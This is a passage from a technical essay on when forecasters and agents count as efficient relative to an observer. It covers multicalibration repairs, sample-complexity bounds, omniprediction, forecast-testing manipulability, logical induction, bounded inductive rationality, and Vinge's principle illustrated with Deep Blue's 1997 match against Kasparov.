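| Oracle access | also predictions for any other patient it asks about | about s·q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | also the program itself | doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε |

Here s is the size of the circuits that run the board's tests, and q is the number of questions allowed in each test. Passing at the first level is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy, and passing at the second to multicalibration. None of the bounds depends on how complicated the real world is.

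The jump at the third level occurs because the observer can use the agent's correct answers to find its errors. In a social network, a clique is a group of people who all know each other. Suppose an agent counts cliques of three correctly but guesses at cliques of four. The observer may be too slow to count cliques of four directly, but it can ask the agent how many cliques of three each person's acquaintances form, then add up the answers and divide by four. The result shows whether the agent's guess is too high or too low. Dwork and colleagues repeat this step for larger and larger cliques. Assuming that counting cliques is as hard as experts believe, they prove that for some patterns in the world, no predictor of modest size passes every test, even though each test is quick. They conclude that auditors of risk-scoring algorithms, such as those courts use, should at least be allowed to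 query the program. For the same reason, an agent that is efficient relative to a person working alone may not be efficient relative to that person with the agent as an assistant.

### Turning a successful test into a correction

The self-correction argument held that a capable agent would discover any bias that an observer could predict, and remove it. For a fixed test class, an algorithm does exactly this. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues trace it to work by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan from 2009. A simple version uses tests c that assign each case a number between −1 and 1, and whenever the class contains c it also contains −c. The agent begins with any predictions p and searches the class for a test with

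E[c(x)(y − p(x))] ≥ a,

where a is the smallest bias worth removing. If it finds one, it replaces p(x) by p(x) + a·c(x) and searches again. If it finds none, it stops.

To see why it must stop, compare the squared error before and after a repair:

E[(y − p − a·c)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2a·E[c(y − p)] + a²·E[c²].

The second term on the right subtracts at least 2a², because the test found a bias of at least a. The third adds at most a², because c² is never more than 1. Each repair therefore lowers the squared error by at least a². The squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the agent needs at most 1/a² repairs. If a repair pushes a prediction above 1 or below 0, the agent moves it back to 1 or 0, which brings it closer to the outcome.

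In the wind case, let c be 1 in a west wind and −1 in an east wind. Outcomes exceed the forecast by 0.3 on average in a west wind and fall short of it by 0.3 in an east wind, so E[c(y − p)] = 0.3. With a = 0.3, one repair changes the forecasts to 80% and 20%, and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of exactly a². The general bound for this value of a is eleven repairs.

Multicalibration needs tests that also depend on the prediction, such as "a west wind and a forecast of 60%". Every repair changes which days have a forecast of 60%, so removing one bias may create another that an earlier check had ruled out. In the market model of Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, trading on one pattern likewise produced new ones. Multicalibration repairs must eventually end, however, because each one removes part of a limited amount of squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that one can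 make any existing predictor multicalibrated, however badly calibrated it is, with almost no loss of accuracy, so this kind of fairness does not require a less accurate predictor. If the repairs change the predictions a lot, the predictions become more accurate.

The self-correction argument had to assume that the agent can represent the pattern, looks for it, and acts on what it finds. The algorithm does all three, but only for patterns that tests in the class can detect. After the last repair, no test in the class reveals a bias of size a or more, though tests outside it may.

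An agent also needs surprisingly little understanding to pass these tests. The final predictor is only somewhat larger than the circuits for the tests, even if the true probabilities are far too complicated for it to compute. Dwork and colleagues note that this makes it possible to build a model that withstands very powerful scrutiny, but also an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection will detect. An agent could therefore be efficient relative to all of us and still be wrong about how the world works.

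### What the search needs

Few test classes are small enough to search one test at a time. If a medical record answers 100 yes-or-no questions, specifying four of the answers can define almost 63 million different groups. The basic algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of groups. They show that a faster search is possible when the class has a helpful structure, but that in general the problem is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when some rule in the class does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can always avoid a running time that grows as some power of the number of groups. The argument that a superintelligence could find any bias we can find is strongest when we had to do the same kind of search, and weaker if a person found the bias by luck or had experience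 that already narrowed the search.

The agent also needs enough data to distinguish a real bias from the chance patterns that data mining turns up, because a repair based on chance makes future predictions worse. Reusing the same data after each repair increases this risk, because the agent chooses its next test based on the last result. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much any single record can influence the test results.

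*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that keeping the average calibration error below ε in every group requires on the order of 1/ε³ samples if the number of groups can grow as even a small power of 1/ε. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough, as for calibration on the whole population. For an error of 1%, 1/ε³ is a million samples and 1/ε² is ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

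A forecaster who learns day by day, without assuming that the weather follows a fixed distribution, faces a similar limit. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that in the worst case the total error after T days grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), even with only three non-overlapping groups, if group membership may depend on the forecast. Other researchers have found methods for plain calibration whose error grows slightly more slowly. At the T^(2/3) rate, the average daily error is about T^(−1/3), which takes about a million days, or 2,700 years, to fall to 1%. Ordinary weather is not a worst case, but an agent whose forecasts of rare events must satisfy an observer may have too few such events to learn from.

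Finding no error is weak evidence of calibration when the observer has too few samples. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) studies how far a set of predictions is from the nearest perfectly calibrated set. It constructs two worlds with many rare kinds of case. In one, each rare case is a fair coin toss, and in the other, all cases of the same kind have the same outcome. The predictions are the same in both worlds, but their distance from calibration differs substantially. An observer cannot tell which world the samples come from until the same kind of case appears twice. With a million equally common kinds, this typically takes about a thousand samples.

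All these guarantees for learning from a fixed sample assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Suppose the climate changes so that it rains on half of all days, whatever the wind. The repaired forecaster still forecasts 80% and 20%, so its squared error rises to 0.34, compared with 0.25 without the repair. An observer who hears about the change can again predict the forecaster's errors.

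New measurements have a similar effect. As Dwork and colleagues remark, a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine who will repay a loan. An agent that sees only genomes may pass every test that uses genomes, then fail when an observer checks its predictions against bank statements. Giving the agent the statements and resuming the repairs fixes this. Each new source of data that reveals a large bias also permits a large reduction in squared error, so new sources can reveal large biases only a limited number of times.

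### From predictions to decisions

A predictable bias matters to a decision only if correcting it would change what someone does. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9, so carrying it is best when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who trusts the constant forecast of 50% will carry it every day. Someone who knows about the wind will do the same, since even a 20% chance is above the threshold, so the bias causes no extra loss.

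Now suppose that an indoor party means a loss of 0.4 in any weather, and that rain at an outdoor party means a loss of 1. The host should move indoors if the chance of rain is above 40%. A host who follows the constant forecast holds every party indoors and always loses 0.4. A host who watches the wind holds parties outdoors in an east wind, where the expected loss is 0.2, and loses 0.3 on average. The forecast's bias was harmless for the umbrella decision, but here it leaves room for a better strategy.

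*Omnipredictors*, a 2021 paper by Gopalan and others, asks for predictions that leave no such room for a whole range of decisions. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the goal as a single model that a decision-maker can train first and apply later to whichever loss turns out to matter. A loss ℓ gives the cost of each action for each outcome. Let k(p) be the best action if p is the true probability. Then p is an omnipredictor, relative to a class C of rival decision rules, if for every loss in the range

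E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every rule c in C.

This is instrumental efficiency relative to an observer who can think of the rules in C. The 2021 paper showed that a multicalibrated predictor has this property for all convex losses that do not change too sharply.

The reason comes from comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which rain falls with exactly the predicted probability. In the imaginary world, acting on p is the best possible policy by definition, so its average loss is no higher than that of the rival rule c. If p is calibrated, acting on p has the same average loss in both worlds, a property that *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls "No Surprises". If p also passes the tests built from c and the loss function, then c has the same average loss in both worlds, as *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) shows. Acting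 on p therefore has no higher average loss than c in the real world. The constant forecast fails the tests. In its imaginary world, the rule of holding parties outdoors in an east wind would have an average loss of 0.45, which is worse than staying indoors, but in the real world the rule's average loss is 0.3.

This argument uses only multiaccuracy and calibration over the whole population, both of which are easier to achieve than full multicalibration. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and Kanade, 2025) shows that this combination is also useful in other applications. Multiaccuracy is rather weak alone, but adding calibration over the whole population is enough to prove several results that researchers had previously proved only from multicalibration.

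Omniprediction thus shows how epistemic efficiency can lead to instrumental efficiency, but only for decisions that do not affect the outcome, such as moving a party indoors when rain is forecast. It does not cover chess, where a move changes what the opponent does next, or problems where a good plan may require inventing an action that nobody listed. The theorem also compares the agent only with the rules in C, so a person with a better rule outside C may still do better.

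### Passing the tests without knowing anything

These tests can find errors, but most results on using them to recognize a forecaster who really understands the weather are negative. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster whose probabilities are all consistent with each other must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This certainty can be mistaken. For example, the forecaster will be miscalibrated if an opponent, usually called Nature, sees each forecast and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Oakes showed in 1985 that every forecasting rule that doesn't use randomness is miscalibrated on some sequence of weather.

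Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a forecaster who may randomize can do what Oakes had ruled out. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose the weather before the forecast is randomly picked. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, Nature can no longer make it rain only on the days when the forecast is 49%.

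Their later survey gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature, where the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. Suppose Nature had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 1%, and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the forecaster can do just as well without the announcement. So some randomized method is almost certain to be nearly calibrated over a long period, whatever the weather, without using any knowledge of meteorology.

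Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this to almost any test. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it at least 95% of the time. Then some random method, with no prior knowledge of the weather, also passes it at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence of weather. Keeping the test secret does not help much, since an uninformed forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of the tests that might come up.

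Such a forecaster starts out ignorant but can learn from outcomes. To pass a check on west-wind days, where it rains 80% of the time, it must end up saying about 80% on most of those days, and it gets this figure from the outcomes. If the test class contains only the check on all days, saying 50% forever is enough. The theorems therefore undermine the inference from efficiency to knowledge, but not efficiency as a relation between an agent and an observer. They also concern the record as a whole. Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration, which guarantees that past forecasts will eventually match past outcomes, from a stronger property, merging, under which forecasts come to match future outcomes. A calibrated forecaster may still make a long run of errors that an observer can predict.

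Testers can do better by comparing forecasters. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a 2008 test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. If a colleague who watches the wind says 80%, the constant forecaster's 50% is 30 points too low, and the test detects this even if the tester has never thought about wind. Researchers also use indistinguishability to find out whether human experts know something that an algorithm misses. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that if no forecaster in the group knows the truth, each can still pass the kind of test meant to select one who does.

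A tester can also ask what a forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, show that there are tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass, but that these tests must use such predictions. A human expert rarely writes them down for every possible history. A tester can get many of them from a computer program by running it on invented histories, although some of the known tests might take impractically long to expose an ignorant forecaster.

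Computing power also limits which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006; published in *Econometrica* in 2009), Fortnow and Vohra construct a test in which the sequence of rainy and dry days can encode a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails if, after seeing the number, it gives the correct factors a very low probability and they then appear. Someone who knows the true probabilities almost always passes, because factors that are truly improbable seldom appear. An ignorant forecaster has to be ready for any number, so it can pass only if it can factor large numbers, which is probably infeasible for any ordinary computer. The tester only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

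Failing this test does not make a forecaster inefficient relative to the tester. The tester can verify the factors once they appear but cannot work them out beforehand, so it could not have said which forecasts were too high. With a single yes-or-no outcome, telling real outcomes from simulated ones amounted to predicting the error, but with a long sequence, telling them apart can be much easier than predicting the error. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, handles this difference by testing predictions through bets that traders must place before the answer is known.

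## Can a reasoner with limited computing power be impossible to exploit?

Probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. An ideal Bayesian, whose probabilities obey all the laws of probability, must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who knows a computer's program and its input can still be logically uncertain about the output until they work out what the program does. If they don't know the input, they also need to observe it.

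The usual defense of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept some combination of bets that is certain to lose. Every real reasoner fails this standard, because a bookmaker can build such bets from a single logical fact that the reasoner has missed. More computing power would not fully solve the problem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no program can compute the probabilities that several natural proposals assign to the sentences of arithmetic. One of these proposals gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Weaker requirements lead to simpler probabilities, but even with the most natural weakening they remain uncomputable.

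### Betting on theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trader with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner while risking a limited amount. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for each mathematical sentence φ, and it must buy or sell at that price. A share of φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner that sets a price of 75 cents is assigning φ a probability of 75%.

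A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that places orders each day and must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Most sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's wealth depends on how they turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings in every "plausible" world. A plausible world is a way of labeling sentences true or false that basic logic cannot yet rule out from the published theorems. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10,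 the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss does not exploit the market, because no fixed sum covers the possible losses.

A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

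A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. In a simple case, a single trader buys 0.6 − p shares of φ at price p, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The reasoner can set the price at 60 cents, where this trader does nothing. With many sentences, the reasoner uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between $0 and $1. It then looks for prices that this rule leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. At these prices the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. The reasoner finds a close approximation to these prices that lets the trader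 gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain to at most $1.

The reasoner then has to deal with every trader at once. It lists them by pairing each possible program with each polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. Since nobody knows what budget a trader needs, the reasoner includes a copy of each trader for every whole number b, and scales down that copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It adds all the orders together, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), and sets prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing.

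With these weights, all the traders together can never lose more than $2. If any one of them could win without limit, their combined gain would also be unlimited, but it stays below $1. So no trader on the list, which includes every polynomial-time trader, exploits the market.

Suppose a second trader buys 0.3 − p shares of φ and has half the weight of the first. The price is then 50 cents, because at that price the first trader buys exactly as many shares as the second sells. If the second trader keeps losing such bets, it uses up its budget and stops affecting prices. The construction gives a single agent internal competition like that of a market, where people who judge badly lose influence.

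### A distant digit of π

Suppose the nth sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so fast that nobody can compute the digit in the nth sentence by day n. Suppose also that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite sequence of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents.

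To see why, suppose the price kept returning to 15 cents. A trader could sell a share each time, collect 15 cents, and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. The trader would have to keep its unsettled bets small compared with its wealth and might wait a very long time for results, but its winnings would have no limit. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying.

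Every one of these 10-cent prices is wrong, since the true value is $1 if the digit is a 7 and zero if it is not. When the reasoner finally computes a digit, the price falls by 10 cents nine times in ten and rises by 90 cents one time in ten, so the average change is zero, as with Samuelson's well-anticipated prices. An observer with enough computing power to compute the digit first could predict the error every time, so the price is efficient only relative to observers who can't. The example also assumes that guessing the nth digit of π better than chance takes on the order of n steps. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that they know of no proof of this.

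### Which biases disappear

The same reasoning applies to any bias that a fast program can find. Let wᵢ be a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly an observer's rule selects the ith sentence, and let Tᵢ be 1 if that sentence is a theorem and 0 if its negation is. The average bias on the selected sentences is

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this goes to zero for every polynomial-time rule whose weights add up to infinity, provided a polynomial-time program can determine how each selected case turned out before the next one arrives. The weights may depend on the market's prices, as long as they vary continuously with those prices. This is long-run epistemic efficiency with respect to every such rule, including rules that nobody has thought of yet.

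The condition about feedback is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true if a certain very distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot compute the digit in time should price each sentence at 50 cents. After a group of a billion true sentences, nearly everything it called 50% likely has turned out true, so its record looks terrible. Yet nobody with similar computing power could have known beforehand that the prices were too low.

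Logical inductors also learn patterns that nobody can prove in general. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs, a logical inductor still learns to price "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, perhaps centuries before anyone could finish running the program. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares for less than the $1 they pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas after verifying enough of them. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to $1, even while nobody knows which output is correct.

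A person who can see a logical inductor's exact prices can still predict some of its errors easily. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents it is true and therefore underpriced, and at 50 cents it is false and overpriced. Foster and Vohra dealt with a similar problem by randomizing the forecast, but Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the traders instead. Traders' orders must change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one does neither at some price in between. But a person who reads the exact price can tell immediately whether it is too high or too low, so a logical inductor is not epistemically efficient relative to that person on such sentences.

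### Guarantees without a deadline

None of these theorems gives a date by which the prices become good. A logical inductor would still be one if somebody set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day, because the criterion doesn't depend on what happens on any finite number of days. So no track record, however long, can show whether a machine meets it. Efficiency is a stricter standard in this respect, because a machine isn't efficient today if an observer can predict today's errors.

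"Bounded" winnings can also be enormous. The weights in the construction imply that the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 30th trader with a budget of $10, this limit is more than $3 trillion. Its actual winnings may be far smaller, but the proof does not rule out such a sum. The kth trader also starts only on day k. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a 100-bit program may have about 2¹⁰⁰ others ahead of it. Even if each day lasted a nanosecond, that program would not start trading for about 40 trillion years.

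Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. It finds prices by trying one possible list after another, and it cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. They defend it as a theory of good reasoning, and researchers still use it as one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way for an agent to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do, such as whether it will cooperate, before the agent can prove anything about the program's behavior.

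### From prices to choices

An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to choose the action with the highest expected utility may go on avoiding a good action because it wrongly believes the action is bad. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this method fails because it requires beliefs about actions the agent does not take. A bet on what such an action would have earned never pays out, so traders cannot correct a mistaken price.

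Their own criterion uses only rewards that the agent actually receives. On each day t, the agent picks one of a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rival program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward hₜ. A boundedly rational inductive agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also test any hypothesis that it rejects despite being promised more than its own estimate on infinitely many days. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation on some days, and the rejection is justified only if the total of rₜ − hₜ over those days falls without limit, meaning that the rewards fall short of what was promised by an unboundedly large total.

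Suppose the agent can choose each day between a known sum x, which varies from day to day, and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. This promise is always accurate, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average in its tests, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push this minimum toward 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average, which requires almost always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above 0.5.

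Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a daily allowance, such as 1/(t·i²) on day t for the ith hypothesis. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity, so even a discredited one can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per day shrinks toward zero, so these tests do not make the agent overestimate its rewards in the long run.

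### How close this comes to instrumental efficiency

The hypotheses correspond to an observer's strategies. If an observer can think of a strategy that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, and the strategy yields that reward when tested, the agent has to raise its estimate and then obtain that much. So if a fast program can always identify an option that yields at least some known reward, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those known rewards. Omniprediction gave a similar guarantee only for decisions that do not affect the outcome. This guarantee also applies when rewards and later options depend on what the agent does, or on what somebody predicts it will do.

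Such predictions can make a correct choice look like a mistake. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program turns it down and 0 if it accepts. An observer who sees the agent take the 0.5 can truthfully say that the offer would have paid 1. But the agent gets nothing whenever it accepts the offer, so an agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. One should therefore judge a proposed strategy by what the agent earns when following it.

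The agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it guards against. Otherwise one of them could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent won't choose, and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis and have no reason to reject it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. A reasoner with limited computing power can therefore satisfy the criterion relative to observers with slightly less computing power, but not relative to all observers with the same amount.

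### What the tests can miss

The agent may never try a strategy that no hypothesis recommends, and it may try a good option only in bad conditions. Suppose two agents play a game every day in which each gets 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. A theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that both can meet the criterion while choosing B almost every day. In their construction, each agent tests A only on days when the other chooses B, so A always yields 0 and every hypothesis that recommends it fails. An observer could tell them to switch to A together, which would double their rewards.

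Irreversible errors are a more serious problem. The criterion is myopic, since it ignores a decision's effects on later rewards, and it relies on the agent being able to test a hypothesis repeatedly. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.9 every day. A second option remains available until the agent takes it, but it gives no reward and leaves only worthless options afterward. A hypothesis recommends the second option every day and falsely predicts a reward of 1. While the agent keeps taking the 0.9, it cannot keep its estimates as high as 1 without overestimating, so the hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects. The criterion then requires the agent to test the hypothesis, and a single test leaves it with only worthless options. From then on, the agent can satisfy the criterion by expecting and receiving no reward, although a person who refused the second option would have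 earned 0.9 every day.

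## What should an observer conclude from a surprising move?

The guarantees for bounded reasoners concern averages over an infinite sequence of decisions. An observer usually has much less evidence, perhaps one strange move by a supposedly more capable agent, and must decide whether it was a mistake.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Some surprises are unavoidable because, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well by making those moves. To build a better player than themselves, its programmers therefore had to give up being able to foresee its moves. The argument doesn't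 apply to tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play. Observers can also still predict some things about a stronger player's moves, and even a beginner can be confident that a champion will not allow checkmate on the next turn.

Vinge's principle, like efficiency, is relative to an observer's computing power. A reader of the Arbital page objects that we could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its computations on paper. The reader is right in theory, but the observer in Vinge's principle has to make the prediction without a machine and in time for it to be useful. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it searched between 100 and 200 million positions per second. A person who checked one position a second would need three to six years to reproduce one second of this search.

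The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about an intelligence greater than ours and had the story rejected on the grounds that nobody could write it. We can still know something about such an agent. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an observer becoming less sure which actions an agent will take and more sure how they will turn out. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, but you need to believe that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

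The essay also imagines a weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same move for either of them in any position, so believing that Kasparov is better changes only the weak player's prediction of who will win. Confidence in that prediction should depend on the opponent. An amateur could be sure of losing to Deep Blue, but Campbell thought a draw was the most likely result of the 1997 match, and he still expected a draw going into the last game.

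Commenters on the essay point out that much simpler things are predictable in the same way. You can predict the temperature of a thermostat-controlled room without knowing when the heating will come on, and that a pinball will end up in the hole without knowing how it will bounce. One of them answers that the pinball differs from a chess master. You can work out where the ball will end up if you know the probability of every bounce, but you can't work out who will win from the probability of each of Kasparov's moves unless you also know that he is trying to win.

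### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

If Deep Blue plays a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage that the opponent missed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the opponent was probably right to think it bad, because RandomBlue picks its moves by chance.

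To put numbers on this, take a position with two moves, A and B, and suppose that a strong program will play the rest of the game whoever chooses between them. An observer rates A at a 70% chance of winning. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that B is brilliant and wins 90% of the time, and that otherwise it wins about 45.6% of the time. On average B is therefore worth

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 45.6% ≈ 50%.

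An agent that always picks the better move will play B only if B is brilliant, so when this agent plays B, the observer should raise its chance of winning to 90%. The observer expected the agent to play B 10% of the time. RandomBlue matches the observer's probabilities, so it also plays B 10% of the time, whether or not B is brilliant. After RandomBlue plays B, the observer should give it only a 50% chance of winning. Before the move, the observer would have given the first agent a 72% chance and RandomBlue 68%. This four-point gap is small, but it comes from a single choice, and a real RandomBlue chooses every move this way.

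### How much depends on the error rate

Most agents are neither perfect nor random. Let e be the probability that an agent picks the worse of the two moves. By Bayes' rule, once it has played B, the odds that B is brilliant are

0.1 × (1 − e) to 0.9 × e.

| How the agent chooses | Chance that B is brilliant | Agent's chance of winning after B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better move | 100% | 90% |
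| The worse move 5% of the time | 68% | 76% |
| The worse move 20% of the time | 31% | 59% |
| At random | 10% | 50% |

Since A would have given the agent a 70% chance, B is bad news for the agent's opponent only if the agent's error rate is below one in twelve, or about 8%. Above that rate, the opponent should be pleased to see B, even though the agent still picks the better move most of the time.

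The conclusion also depends on how absurd B looked at first. Suppose the observer gave B only a 1% chance of being brilliant. If an agent with a 5% error rate plays B, that chance rises to just 16%, and the agent's chance of winning is 53%. A surprising move is therefore probably strong only if the agent blunders less often than moves that look this absurd turn out to be brilliant. Elga's reaction to a forecast of raining eggplants follows the same arithmetic.

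A single error rate is a simplification. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a statistical model in which the probability of a move depends on its value compared with the other moves and on the player's rating. If strong players make small slips much more often than terrible blunders, an apparently terrible move by a strong player is less likely to be a mistake than a fixed error rate would imply. This assumes that the player's errors come from misjudgment, since a malfunction may be just as likely to produce a terrible move as a slightly inferior one.

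### Kasparov and the random move

Deep Blue had such a malfunction in the first game of the 1997 match. It was losing and was calculating which move would prolong the game the most. At the last second it switched to a very bad move, and the game was soon over. In the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell explains that a bug had made the program play a random move. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic behind it. Boyd (2015) recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence.

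Kasparov resigned the second game in a possibly drawn position, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Campbell theorizes that Kasparov overlooked the draw because he assumed that Deep Blue was incapable of a mistake that would allow one. Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, said it was ridiculous to think the random move had affected him. Greengard instead blames a moment in the second game when Kasparov set a trap that usually caught computers and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. After that, Greengard says, the computer got "the benefit of the doubt", so Kasparov did not look for the draw when a bad move by Deep Blue allowed it.

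The two accounts disagree about what impressed Kasparov, and both are secondhand. But in both, he underestimated how often the machine made mistakes. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that later analysis of the computer's logs found several big mistakes.

An observer who assumes every strange move has a good hidden reason will conclude that the agent makes no errors, even when it does. Measuring the error rate requires an independent check, such as a stronger chess engine reviewing the moves afterward. Even without such a check, Kasparov would have done well to look for the draw before resigning, since looking would have taken only time and effort.

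### Readings of an apparent mistake

Chess players explain a move after seeing it, whereas people arguing about future AI often try to predict what it will do. Suppose someone claims that a paperclip maximizer will do X, but we can think of a plan Y that we think would make more paperclips. On Arbital, Yudkowsky infers that the agent will not do X, or that if it does, either Y has a flaw we missed or X will make more paperclips than we expected. He recommends that we usually just say it would not do X, because the possibility that we misjudged X or Y gives us no particular reason to expect X.

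That answer applies to predictions, and it is only as good as the assumption that the agent is efficient. It also doesn't show that the agent will do Y, because a third plan may be better than both. Once we have reliably seen the agent do X, we have to choose between the other explanations.

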